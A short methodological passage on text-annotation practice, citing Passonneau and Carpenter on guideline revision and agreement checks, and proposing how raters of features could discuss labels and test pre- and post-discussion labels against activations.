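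A common procedure in text annotation keeps the benefits of discussion without that loss. As Passonneau and Carpenter describe it, researchers write guidelines, have two or more people annotate a sample independently, measure their agreement, and revise the guidelines until agreement is high enough. A single annotator then usually labels each remaining item. Passonneau and Carpenter object that few projects check whether the sample was representative. A feature study could limit discussion to a pilot set and have at least two people rate the rest independently.

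If raters do discuss the main set, the researchers can keep the labels from before and after the discussion and test both on new inputs. The discussion corrected mistakes if the later labels predict the activations better, but it only brought the raters closer together if the labels agree more and predict no better.
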